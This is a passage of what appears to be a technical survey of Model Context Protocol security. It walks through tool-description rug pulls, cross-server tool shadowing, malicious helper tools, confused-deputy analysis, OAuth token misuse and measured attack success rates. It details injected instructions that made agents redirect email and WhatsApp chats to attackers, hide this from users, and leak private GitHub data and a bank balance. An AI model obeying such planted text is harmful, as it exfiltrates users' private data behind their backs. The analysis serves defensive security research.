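Change notices are now opt-in. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a client opens a stream to the server and requests the types of notice it wants. The server confirms which of these it will send and must not send any others. When the client is notified that the tool list has changed, it should discard its cached copy, even if that copy is still fresh.

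A one-hour lifetime is plausible in practice. An example in the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* documentation for its PHP software kit gives tool lists a lifetime of 3,600,000 milliseconds and public scope, although the kit's defaults are zero and private. Suppose the weather server uses the same lifetime and the client has not subscribed to notices:

| Time | Event | Definition in use |
|---|---|---|
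| 09:00 | The client fetches the list and the user approves the server | D0 |
| 09:10 | The operator changes the server's code and replaces D0 with D1 | D0 |
| 09:30 | The user asks for a forecast; the cached list is still fresh | D0, but the new code handles the call |
| 10:00 | The lifetime ends, but the client does not need the list yet | D0, now stale |
| 10:20 | The user asks again; the client fetches the list | D1, fresh for another hour |

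The client follows the caching rules throughout and still ends up with the hostile definition, because the rules only check whether the list has expired and never compare D1 with D0. At 09:30 the list counts as fresh but is already out of date, which is why the specification calls the lifetime a "freshness hint, not a guarantee". At 10:20 the list is up to date and contains the hostile definition.

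Notices would not have prevented this either. If the client had subscribed and the server had sent a notice at 09:10, the client would have loaded D1 at 09:30, 50 minutes earlier than it did. A notice indicates only that something has changed, not what changed or whether the user would accept it. The specification also states only that servers "should" send notices, and an attacker can leave them out. The list of changes in the Model Context Protocol's July revision includes no hash or signature that would let a client verify a definition.

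McCaffrey judges the risk of a malicious server setting a very long cache lifetime to be minimal, because clients can ignore the hint. This is reasonable for a rug pull, since a long lifetime keeps D0 in use. A long lifetime matters more when an honest operator discovers a break-in and removes D1, because clients that cached D1 may keep using it until it expires. Under public scope, a shared gateway may also pass D1 on to more users.

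A client can clear these copies when it receives a notice that the tool list has changed. *Caching hints*, part of the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK, describes a client that deletes the cached list as soon as a notice arrives. But a client may miss the notice if its stream has broken, and some clients don't act on notices they receive. In *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a request on Cursor's forum, a user reports that Cursor's command-line client ignored these notices until the user restarted the session.

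### Tools that change on a web page

Tools can change even faster when a web page offers them to an agent in the browser through WebMCP. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied pages that load a hostile script from a third party, such as an advertising supplier. The script can remove the page's tools, replace them or add its own. This is not strictly a rug pull, because the attacker does not own the site and the study did not model user approval. But it exploits the same gap, since the tools can change between the agent's first look at the page and its later actions.

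The researchers gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5-flash four tasks: searching a knowledge base, sending a sales report, paying for a shopping cart and updating a graphics driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the hostile tool and the tool sent task data to the attacker.

| What the script did | Attack success rate | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a tool under the same name | 94% | 18% |
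| Registered the name before the real tool | 100% | 17% |
| Added a tool whose description called it a required step | 59% | 81% |
| Hid such an instruction in a very long description | 36% | 85% |

Replacing a tool works so well because the model receives only the false version and has nothing to compare it with. Both replacement attacks succeeded every time against two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and almost as often against newer ones. The newer models resisted misleading descriptions better, with the average attack success rate falling from 74% to 59%. Completion rates for replacement were low because the test tools broke the task at its first step. A real attacker could return a plausible answer and let the task continue, so the low rates offer limited reassurance.

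The study's results on timing are harder to interpret. The attack always worked when the script replaced a tool before the agent started, and never worked when the script did so after the agent had fetched the tool list. Lee and colleagues conclude that the replacement has to happen before the first call to the tool, but two of their three failed timings also came before that call. The cut-off seems more likely to be when the agent fetches the list. But that is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which the script waited for a trigger during the task and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

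Lee and colleagues tested two defences. They recorded where each tool came from and rejected a second tool with the same name from elsewhere, to prevent replacement. They also limited the data that third-party tools could receive, to protect against misleading descriptions. Each defence reduced the success rate of the attacks it targeted to 0%, even though agents still called the target tool in most attempts.

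The researchers simulated these checks outside the browser and used a software substitute for Chrome's WebMCP support. In a real browser, a script from another company normally runs with the same rights as the page's own code, so the browser would have to track which script registered each tool.

### Packages, voice apps and browser extensions

Other software markets have had the same problem. In 2018, the volunteer who maintained event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, handed it over to a stranger, who added a dependency with code to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet app. The developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, sold it in 2020, and Google removed it as malware in 2021. In both cases, the new owner could use ordinary updates to reach people who already trusted the product.

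Invariant Labs compares MCP rug pulls to attacks on PyPI, where it says attackers can modify packages after uploading them. But a PyPI publisher cannot replace the files of an existing version and has to release a new one, so developers who pin the version and its checksum keep the code they reviewed. Users can do the same with local MCP servers but not with remote ones.

Alexa skills, the third-party apps for Amazon's voice assistant, are a closer match for remote servers. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 skills that found weak vetting and changes to the skills' backends after approval. Those backends ran outside Amazon's store, so approval did not prevent a skill's behaviour from changing.

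If an update to a Chrome extension asks for powerful new permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. This does not stop an extension from misusing permissions it already has. A similar rule would miss many MCP rug pulls, because a changed tool description can exploit the agent's existing permissions without asking for new ones.

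## Tool shadowing: one server alters the use of another's tools

In tool shadowing, text from one server changes how an agent uses another server's tools. The attacker needs no access to the other server or to the user's account there. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) assumes an attacker who controls only the tool definitions on their own server. That control was enough to redirect email sent with a trusted tool.

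### One context for all servers

A host keeps its servers from reading each other's data, but it puts all their tool definitions into one context, along with its own built-in tools and the conversation. The model processes the whole context before it picks a tool and fills in the arguments, so a sentence in any definition can affect any call.

Running each server in a sandbox does not prevent shadowing, because a sandbox restricts what a server's code can do and shadowing needs only the text of a tool description. MCP also has no rule that limits a description to its own tool. Such a rule would be awkward, since legitimate descriptions often mention other tools, for instance to advise the model to search for a file before opening it.

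With *n* connected servers, each can influence the other *n* − 1, giving *n*(*n* − 1) directed routes. Five servers have 20 routes and ten have 90. Most of these routes are harmless because most servers are honest, but a single malicious server among ten can influence the other nine and the host's built-in tools. A user who adds a trivial server to a host that already handles email and files exposes all of those tools to the new server's text. Hosts that load tool definitions only when a task needs them have fewer open routes at any moment.

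The shared context also exposes data. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a tool whose description contains an instruction for the model to forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The conversation may include results from every other server the agent has used. The attacker could also choose a trigger that appears only with valuable data, such as an access key.

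### The redirected email

For its second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server supplied a tool for sending email, and a malicious one supplied a tool that supposedly added numbers. The addition tool's description falsely claimed that, because of a technical problem, the email tool had to send every message to one particular address, with the real recipient named in the body. It also warned that doing otherwise would cause a crash and lost data, and instructed the model not to mention this rule to the user.

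The user then asked the agent to email someone at a stated address:

1. The model chose the trusted email tool, which was the right one.
2. It filled in the attacker's address as the recipient.
3. Cursor passed the call to the trusted server, which sent the email to the attacker.

The agent never called the addition tool. The malicious server only had to supply the tool's definition, and the attacker received the data by email. The agent's messages to the user did not mention the new recipient, which appeared only in the arguments of the email tool call.

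The model depends on text in its context to learn how the email tool works, and the false rule resembles the technical notes in real tool descriptions. But the attacker had to name the email tool, which meant knowing or guessing what the user had connected. That is not difficult for popular servers, whose tool names are public.

The agent in this experiment is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Shaikh and Montaruli classify references to other tools as a separate type of attack and link it to CWE-441, MITRE's catalogue entry for confused deputies. *Think Twice Before You Act* calls the technique "cross-tool description poisoning" and finds that several existing prompt injection defences work poorly against it.

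### The WhatsApp demonstration

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a rug pull. The user had connected a trusted WhatsApp server and an attacker-controlled server whose only tool returned a fact of the day.

| Stage | What happened | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| First launch | The attacker's server supplied a harmless definition | The harmless description, if the host showed descriptions at all |
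| Second launch | The server supplied a new description with false rules for sending WhatsApp messages | Nothing, because the host gave no notice of the change |
| Reading chats | The agent listed recent chats with the trusted WhatsApp tool | An ordinary WhatsApp call |
| Sending a message | The model filled in the attacker's number and added the list of chats to the text | A request to approve a WhatsApp message to a phone number, apparently reading "Hi" |

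The approval prompt in the last row contained the evidence, but the recipient was a bare phone number, which people who rely on their contact list may not recognise. The message appeared to say only "Hi" because a long run of spaces after it pushed the stolen chats beyond the right edge of the field. A user would have had to scroll sideways to see the chats, and Cursor did not show a scroll bar.

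The user's own WhatsApp account sent the data to the attacker in a message, so WhatsApp's encryption gave no protection. A firewall that blocked the attacker's server would not have stopped the message either.

Invariant Labs says the attack exposes the user's entire chat history, but only if that history is in the context. The false rule covered only the result of an earlier call that listed chats, so the attacker would get whatever that call had returned. The post gives no success rate. Invariant Labs adds that the attacker could switch the description briefly or for selected users, which would make the attack hard to trace.

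### Tests on four hosts

Li and Gao repeated the email attack on Cursor, Claude Desktop, Cline and Windsurf, another code editor with a built-in agent. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on each host except Claude Desktop, which ran only the Claude model. They tested each of the ten combinations of host and model five times. They present the runs as evidence that the attack is feasible, not as an estimate of how often it works.

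The attack succeeded in most settings on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, with one failure for GPT-4o on Windsurf. Every host except Cline collapsed the details of a tool call into a short summary by default, so the user saw confirmation that the email was sent but not the address it went to.

Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call and displayed a notice that the request appeared to violate its usage policy. In other runs it displayed the notice but still made the call. Since Claude Sonnet 4 followed the false rule on other hosts, the blocking probably came from something specific to Claude Desktop, such as a filter or its system prompt. A notice that doesn't reliably stop the call may be worse than none, because the user will assume that nothing was sent.

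In the study's related tests of tool poisoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the injected instructions even though its displayed reasoning had identified them as abnormal. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are little evidence of how often current models would comply. The hosts' part in the attack does not depend on the model. They ran whatever call the model proposed, and only Claude Desktop appeared to check the call's arguments.

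### Shadowing through a tool's result

An attacker can also shadow another server's tool through a tool result, as in Kosman's example of a calculator with a hostile error message. Invariant Labs came close to this in a second WhatsApp experiment, without a malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, which the agent read when it listed recent chats. The agent then leaked the user's contacts in the next message it sent. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection rather than shadowing, because the hostile text came through the same server whose tool the agent misused.

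The evidence conflicts on whether attacks work better through tool results or tool descriptions. Invariant Labs found the injected message slightly harder to get working than a poisoned description. The message had to imitate the format of the chat list, and the company suggests that models may give tool results less authority than descriptions. Li and Gao found the opposite. Their malicious tool failed on purpose and returned an error message that led the model to misuse other tools. Against tools supplied by an MCP server, error messages succeeded in 74% of runs and poisoned descriptions in 60%, averaged over the ten combinations.

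This may be because the WhatsApp message was one entry in a list of other people's chats, whereas Li and Gao's attacker wrote the whole result and presented it as an explanation of how to fix a failed call. The 14-point gap is also too small to be conclusive with 50 runs per average.

### Duplicate and similar names

Developers choose tool names independently, so two servers may both offer a tool called `send_email`. An attacker can create such a collision on purpose and receive calls meant for the trusted tool. The attacker's tool definition needs no instructions to the model, so a scan for suspicious text would find nothing wrong. Some studies also call this shadowing, but it fits the meaning used here only loosely, because the attacker's tool replaces the trusted one rather than altering its use.

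When two servers offer tools with the same name, hosts commonly add the server's name to each tool's name so that the model receives two distinct entries. Cursor did this, but Li and Gao found that it ignored the server's name when it made the call. It always ran the tool from whichever server came first in the configuration file. In one recorded run, two servers offered `send_email`. The model picked the tool from the second server, and Cursor ran the one from the first. The researchers could tell only because each test server returned a different confirmation.

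An attacker could intercept email this way only if their server came before the trusted one in the file, which depends on how the user or an installer added the servers. The flaw could also do harm without an attacker, for example by sending a message from a work account when the user meant a private one. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classed it as a functional issue. The other three hosts did not have this flaw. A host could also prevent it by refusing to load a second tool with the same name.

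A malicious tool can shadow a trusted one even if their names are only similar. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, tested a malicious tool whose name was almost identical to a trusted one. Claude Desktop, Cursor and a host built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each chose the malicious tool in all 15 runs. Imitating a server's name worked just as reliably. The paper describes Cursor's choice between similar names as apparently random, which is hard to reconcile with 15 successes in 15 runs. Some default order probably favoured the malicious tool. If so, the result depends on the set-up as well as the name.

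The same benchmark reports much lower rates for what it calls tool shadowing, of 53.3% on the OpenAI host, 20% on Claude Desktop and 6.7% on Cursor. In this test, the user's prompt asks for a trusted verification tool, and a second tool must then run and alter the verified output, so the figures do not measure the email attack. Yang and colleagues attribute Cursor's low rate to a limit on repeated or successive calls within one turn, not to detection of the attack. This limit would not have prevented the email attack, which needed only one call.

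A server's tools can still affect a conversation after the server is removed. All four hosts that Li and Gao studied restored old conversations after a restart, and the model sometimes chose a tool in the history that belonged to a removed server. The hosts tried to call it without checking that it still existed. The call failed, and the model could then pick a wrong tool instead.

### Helper tools that harvest and pollute data

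Even without any false rules, a malicious tool can interfere with a trusted tool if it is presented as a useful step before or after that tool. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied such tools in *Les Dissonances*. They call the two resulting attacks cross-tool harvesting, in which the malicious tool collects data that belongs to the trusted tool's task, and cross-tool polluting, in which it changes the trusted tool's input or output.

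One of the researchers' targets was a financial news tool that needs a company's stock symbol. They added a tool described as converting company names into symbols. The agent called it first, even though its model, GPT-4o-mini, could already supply the symbols and had used the news tool correctly without help. Whoever controls the converter learns which companies the user is interested in and can return the wrong symbol. In one test run, the converter changed a request about Netflix into one about Nike. Another added tool, described as validating financial data, raised the reported share price by 10% before it reached the user.

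Unlike the bogus addition tool, a helper tool has to run for the attack to work. Its description can be plausible, and the tool may work as described. A reviewer would have to ask why a converter needs the data it requests and whether it ever returns false results.

To measure how many tools are exposed, the team built Chord, a program that attacks a given tool automatically:

1. GPT-4o writes example requests that call for the target tool.
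2. It writes two malicious helpers, one to run before the target and one to run after it.
3. A test agent handles five requests with each helper available. If the agent uses the helper in fewer than three, Chord revises the description and tries again.
4. If a helper gets into the workflow, Chord tests over further sets of five runs whether it can harvest data and whether it can pollute the target's input or output.

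The team collected 281 tools for the agent frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex and ran Chord on the 66 they could set up without paid accounts or elaborate environments. They counted a tool as vulnerable if an attack on it worked in at least one of five runs.

| Attack | Helper runs before the target | Helper runs after it | Either position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper enters the workflow | 47 of 66 | 35 of 66 | 50 of 66 |
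| Helper harvests data | 45 of 66 | 31 of 66 | 48 of 66 |
| Helper pollutes data | 35 of 66 | 25 of 66 | 45 of 66 |

One success in five runs is a low threshold, but many of the attacks far exceeded it. Among the 50 tools with a successful helper, when placed before the target, the median helper got into the workflow in every run. Polluting was less reliable, with half of the vulnerable tools polluted in at least two of five runs. The harvesting figure covers both serious and minor leaks, since the harvested data ranged from home addresses and document contents to search terms.

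The helpers succeeded less often with other models. Those placed before the target entered the workflow 75.2% of the time with GPT-4o, 57.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 25.9% with Llama 4 Scout. Li and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more exposed because they better understand how the helper relates to the target. Three models are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the results have other possible explanations. Llama 4 Scout often failed because it produced invalid calls, and GPT-4o had written the helpers' descriptions, which may have made it more likely to select them.

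The tests did not use MCP servers, but the researchers argue that the attack carries over because MCP agents also choose tools by their descriptions. The researchers added four existing defences to agents facing ten of the vulnerable tools, and none had a clear effect. Most of these defences look for out-of-place instructions or unnecessary tools, but a good helper tool appears relevant and necessary.

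### What the log records

After the email attack, the host's log of tool calls might contain a single line like this:

```
10:42:07  mail-server  send_email  to="relay@example.net"  result="sent"
```

An investigator who reads the log will find a successful call to a trusted tool on a trusted server. The malicious server does not appear in it because nobody called that server. The investigator will probably suspect the mail server, a mistake by the user or an address the model made up. If the company replaces the mail server with another that has a similar tool, the model may continue to follow the false rule.

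Only the recipient is wrong, and the investigator can see that only by comparing the arguments with the user's request. The investigator still cannot tell from the log why the model changed the address. Finding out requires every tool definition that was in the context at 10:42, including those of tools the agent never used. Fetching the definitions again the next day may not help, because after a rug pull the attacker can restore the harmless version, so the host must have stored the text it sent to the model.

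Calls to helper tools do appear in the log, but they look like a sensible step in the task. When two servers have tools with the same name, the log may show the wrong server for a call. In the Cursor run, OpenAI's record showed that the model chose one server's email tool, but the confirmation came from the other server. Li and Gao found the mismatch because they had the full requests and responses and controlled both servers. A company that logs only the names of the tools its agents call would have recorded the wrong server and had no reason to doubt it.

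## How a server gains authority that was granted to others

In the redirected email experiment, the agent used the user's permission to carry out a malicious server's false rule. This kind of failure long predates language models.

### The compiler and the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. It describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

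Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it permission to write to files there so that it could record statistics in a file called STAT. The compiler could also write debugging output to any file the user named.

The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler asked to open BILL, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

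Hardy considers and rejects several checks the compiler could have made. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. It could not refuse all files in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access there. A rule against BILL alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare added the licence.

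Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and no way to state which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two. If the compiler had tried to open BILL with the user's authority, the request would have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

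### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence is an example of what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through, so nobody has to choose a key. To open a file on Unix, a program supplies only the file's name, and the operating system decides whether to allow it. At Tymshare, the user named the file, and the compiler opened it using permission the company had granted.

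A capability is a reference that a program cannot forge, and it both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. In a capability system, the compiler would have held a capability for STAT, and the user would have given it another for the debugging file. A user who knew the name BILL but had no capability for that file could not have passed it to the compiler as the debugging file.

Miller and colleagues warn that removing ambient authority does not guarantee safety. A program that holds many permissions can still go wrong if it tries each one until an action succeeds, so it has to keep track of what each permission is for.

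### The agent as deputy

An agent with several MCP servers is in much the same position as the compiler:

| Role | Tymshare | Agent with MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The model and its host |
| Authority | The licence to write in SYSX | The permissions the user granted to all servers and the host |
| Party without authority | A user who knows a file's name | A server operator who knows or guesses a tool's name |
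| Request | The file name | Text in a tool definition or result |

*Security Like It's 1977*, a post by the code-security company Semgrep, describes the client as accumulating ambient authority from every server it connects to. "Ambient authority" is not an exact fit, because the model selects a tool by name. But the host then supplies whatever credential that tool needs without tracking whose text led to the choice, so it cannot restrict the model to email tools when the request came from the email server.

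The agent version also differs from a more familiar confused deputy, in which the user is the one who lacks permission. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant for everyone's salary. The employee may not open the personnel database, but the assistant may. If R is the set of permitted pairs, the framework's condition is

```
(user, target) ∉ R   and   (agent, target) ∈ R
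```

The remedy is for the agent to act with the user's permissions instead of its own. In a cross-server attack, the user does have permission, and the server behind the request does not:

```
(server, target) ∉ R   and   (user, target) ∈ R   and   (agent, target) ∈ R
```

An agent that acts with exactly the user's permissions would pass the framework's test and still send the user's email to a stranger.

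The analogy is imperfect because a model, unlike a compiler, interprets requests. The compiler took its file name from one place in a command, so a programmer could in principle find every line of code that used it, but a model can treat any text in its context as a request. The compiler would also have overwritten BILL every time, while a model may refuse, and the same text may succeed in one conversation and fail in the next.

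The remedy also transfers poorly to language models. A programmer can write code that always uses one capability for statistics and another for debugging output. A model that holds a capability for each tool still chooses among them after processing text from all sources together, so it can use a valid capability for the wrong purpose. In the NCSC's guidance *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

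David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to the level of that party's. This works well for an agent that summarises emails from strangers. Under MCP, however, a host that loads every server's definitions at the start would have to drop almost all of the agent's privileges before the user typed anything. Capability-based defences for agents therefore use software outside the model to keep each party's authority separate.

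### Three servers and one agent

Suppose a user connects three servers. One reads the user's mail, one posts to the user's public website, and one does arithmetic. The arithmetic server runs locally in a sandbox with no access to files or the network, so it looks like the safest of the three.

| Server | What it can do alone | What its text can cause through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read the user's mail | Publish a post |
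| Web | Publish a post | Read the user's mail |
| Arithmetic | Return a wrong sum | Read the user's mail and publish it |

If the arithmetic server's tool description is poisoned and the model follows it, the attack needs only two calls. The agent reads a message through the mail server, then publishes it through the web server. The attacker reads it on the website. Both honest servers do what the user approved them to do, and the arithmetic server never leaves its sandbox.

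The harm comes from combining the two permissions. The attack uses the mail server to read the mail and the web server to publish it, because the arithmetic server cannot pass the mail on itself. With the web server alone, the agent could still publish something embarrassing, but it would have no mail to leak. A remote arithmetic server would not need the web server, because the agent could send it the mail in a tool call's arguments, as in Invariant Labs' experiment with the addition tool.

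Published tools show the same pattern. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers for three abilities an attacker would need: bringing in outside text, reading private data, and sending data out. A language model and human reviewers flagged 5,666 tools from their descriptions. The researchers then ran the flagged tools through a real host and confirmed 1,062, or 8.7% of the 12,230.

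| Confirmed abilities | Tools |
|---|---|
| Brings in outside text only | 472 |
| Reads private data only | 391 |
| Sends data out only | 180 |
| Two of the three | 17 |
| All three | 2 |

Of the 1,062 confirmed tools, two could carry out the whole attack alone, and the other 1,060 become dangerous only in combination. More than a quarter of the servers, 370 in all, had at least one confirmed tool. The sample includes only servers that ran from ready-made packages, so it leaves out purely remote ones.

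### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, turns these three abilities into a test that users can apply. An agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Willison counts almost anything as external communication, including loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click.

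In the three-server example, the web server provides external communication. The mail server provides both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can email the user. The trifecta therefore remains even if the user removes the arithmetic server. A stranger's email could contain the same instructions as the poisoned description.

According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed such attacks in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. They cannot do this for users who combine their own tools, as MCP encourages. MCP's maintainers have since adopted the test. A March 2026 post on the MCP blog about tool annotations describes risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server". The post cites a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The code-running tool might be part of the host,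 so a review of only the connected servers could miss it.

The best-known case involved just one server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 26 May, tested GitHub's official MCP server with Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop. The user had one public code repository and several private ones:

1. The attacker opened an issue, a kind of public bug report, in the public repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could do this. The issue contained instructions for an agent.
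2. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent read the hostile issue, then read the private repositories with the user's permission.
4. It opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository and included what it had found.

Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, their salary and their plan to move to South America. The same day, Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* identified all three parts of the trifecta in this one server.

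The server was not malicious, and Invariant Labs stresses that its code had no flaw for GitHub to patch. The attack was ordinary indirect prompt injection, like the second WhatsApp experiment. The agent was still a confused deputy, because it used the owner's access to private repositories on behalf of an attacker who could only post in the public one. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "always allow" and stop checking. Invariant Labs does not report a success rate.

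Zhao and colleagues consider hostile content the more realistic threat, because an attacker with a malicious server has to get someone to install it. People do install such servers, as they did with the postmark-mcp package. But vetting every server carefully would not have protected a user in the GitHub case.

The trifecta tests only for data theft. Hostile text can still lead an agent to delete files or change a payment when the agent has no access to private data and no way to send data out. The test also doesn't measure how likely an attack is to work, and many useful assistants fail it. For example, an assistant that can read and answer email has all three abilities.

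### Misused tokens

In the attacks described so far, the attacker worked through the model. The wrong party can also gain permissions through the credentials that represent them, without any model involved.

Many remote servers use OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. The user logs in at an authorization server, which issues the program an access token to send with each request. Anyone who obtains the token can usually use it wherever it is valid.

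**Replay at another server.** Cross-server escalation can happen without prompt injection when a server's operator reuses a token at another server. Suppose a weather server and a calendar server rely on the same authorization server, and the client sends the weather server a token with every call. If the calendar server accepts any genuine token from that authorization server, the weather server's operator can use the user's token to read the calendar.

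The defence is to bind each token to an audience, the server it is meant for. The June 2025 authorization rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required clients to name the target server when requesting a token, and required servers to reject tokens meant for anyone else. According to the July 2026 text (Model Context Protocol, 2026), binding depends on the authorization server supporting it.

Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers mainly pass requests to another company's service. The easiest way to build one is to forward the client's token to that service unchanged. MCP's security guidance calls this **token passthrough**. The specification forbids it, because a server must not accept a token that was not explicitly issued for it.

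The guidance gives several reasons for the ban. The service behind the server may accept the token as if the server had checked it. Rate limits and monitoring may depend on which program a token belongs to, so clients can get around them if tokens work everywhere. The service's logs may show the wrong program as the source of a request, which makes investigation harder. Someone with a stolen token can also use the server as a proxy to extract data. The ban covers even servers that only relay requests, because they may need security controls later.

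**OAuth proxies.** A server that connects many MCP clients to an outside service may identify itself to that service with a single fixed client ID. If it also lets new clients register themselves automatically, an attacker can exploit a consent the user gave earlier:

1. The user connects through the proxy and consents. The service's authorization server stores a cookie in the user's browser as a record of consent for the proxy's ID.
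2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives a return address under the attacker's control, and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks the link. The authorization server recognises the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The login code goes to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can use the outside service as the user.

The user consented to one client, and the proxy extended that consent to another. To prevent this, the proxy must keep its own list of the clients each user has approved, and ask the user to approve any new client before contacting the outside service. Its consent page must name the client and show the return address, which must exactly match the registered one.

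Under the heading "Confused Deputy Problem", MCP's guidance describes an attack on a proxy in which the attacker poses as a client. No server gains another server's permissions in this attack. A developer who follows every instruction in that section secures the proxy but does nothing to stop an agent from obeying hostile text.

### What the July 2026 revision closes and opens

The July 2026 revision tightened several of these rules. One change addresses mix-up attacks, in which a client attributes a response to the wrong authorization server and may then send a login code to an attacker. According to *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a post from the network-security company Tigera, MCP is especially exposed because a single host may be registered with a dozen authorization servers, many of which it discovered while running.

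Clients must now check the issuer, a field that identifies which authorization server sent a response, before they exchange the code for a token. Under the Model Context Protocol proposal behind this change, the check is required only if the response includes an issuer, and authorization servers "SHOULD" include one but don't have to. The attack remains possible where they leave it out, although the protocol's release post presents the change as closing the hole.

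The revision also binds a client's own credentials to the authorization server that issued them. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that a client may not reuse them at another server, where a malicious operator could collect them. Automatic client registration, which the proxy attack needs, is now deprecated but continues to work, so proxies that support it still need the consent checks.

The revision also creates a new risk by removing sessions. Before July, a server could link a series of requests through a session ID, which was sent in a message header outside the model's context. Now a server that needs to keep track of something, such as a shopping cart, returns a handle in a tool result, and the model copies the handle into later calls as an argument. According to the release post, this is an improvement because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools.

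Hostile text in the same context might therefore lead the model to reveal the handle to another server or replace it with one the attacker supplied. Kale (2026), a developer of agent systems, warns in the article *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that a handle obtained or planted this way is a valid credential.

That is true only of servers that break MCP's rules. A server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and it should store each handle with the user's verified ID. If it does, a stolen handle fails because the thief is a different user, and a planted one fails because it belongs to the attacker. If it doesn't, the attacker could use a stolen handle to open the user's cart, or a planted one to get the user's agent to put private data into a cart the attacker can read. MCP only recommends linking handles to users (a "SHOULD"), so some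 servers probably won't do it.

Even a careful server cannot detect an agent that misuses its own user's handle, because the user's ID matches the handle and only the reason for the call is wrong.

### Why correct OAuth does not stop the agent

*Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025) demonstrates the limits of OAuth with a real bank account. Croce and South added fewer than 25 lines to the example weather server in Anthropic's documentation. The additions were a tool that sent data to an outside address and a prompt template for "personalized weather advice". The template presented the user's bank balance as useful for deciding, for instance, between a taxi and public transport.

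Claude Desktop was also connected to a server for the British bank Monzo, which one of the researchers had authorized through OAuth. When the researcher used the weather template, the agent found the bank's tool, read the balance of £1,469.36 and sent the balance and the user's location to the outside address.

The weather server never held a token for the bank. Suppose the bank's server were remote and followed every July 2026 rule. Its checks would turn out as follows:

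| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the token genuine and still valid? | Yes |
| Was it issued for the bank's server? | Yes |
| Did the right authorization server issue it? | Yes |
| Did the user allow access to the balance? | Yes |
| Did the user want this call, or did another server's text cause it? | OAuth has no such check |

The bank's server would receive the same request if the user had asked for the balance. OAuth establishes that the client may act for the user, which is true in both cases. It does limit the damage through token scopes, since a token that can only read a balance cannot make a payment. In the GitHub case, a token restricted to the public repository would have prevented access to the private ones.

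Claude Desktop asked for approval before each call, including the one that sent the balance out. The researcher playing the user approved every call, so the demonstration does not show how often real users would. The attack also required the victim to have a connected bank account and a login that had not expired.

A host could check each call before running it, but common frameworks leave this to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited LangChain, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are allowed. In a test with LangChain and a simulated shop, a call that redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account ran because the tool existed and the account number had the right format. The July revision lets gateways authorize calls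 by the tool name in a message header, which also doesn't check the values.

A list of permitted accounts would have stopped that payout. Leaks are harder to stop, because the data can go to a destination the agent is allowed to use. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if such a destination is also visible to outsiders, no permission system can prevent leaks to it without considering the content or amount of the data. The public GitHub repository was one such destination, and so is any remote server the attacker operates.

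## Attack success rates in controlled tests

Most of these attacks depend first on the model following hostile text, since a permission check matters only after the model has proposed a call. Researchers measure how often models do so by running the same attacks many times and reporting an attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attack worked. Published averages for individual models range from 0.4% to nearly 100%. The models differ a great deal, as do the attack texts and the researchers' definitions of success.

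### Twelve set-ups and eighteen models

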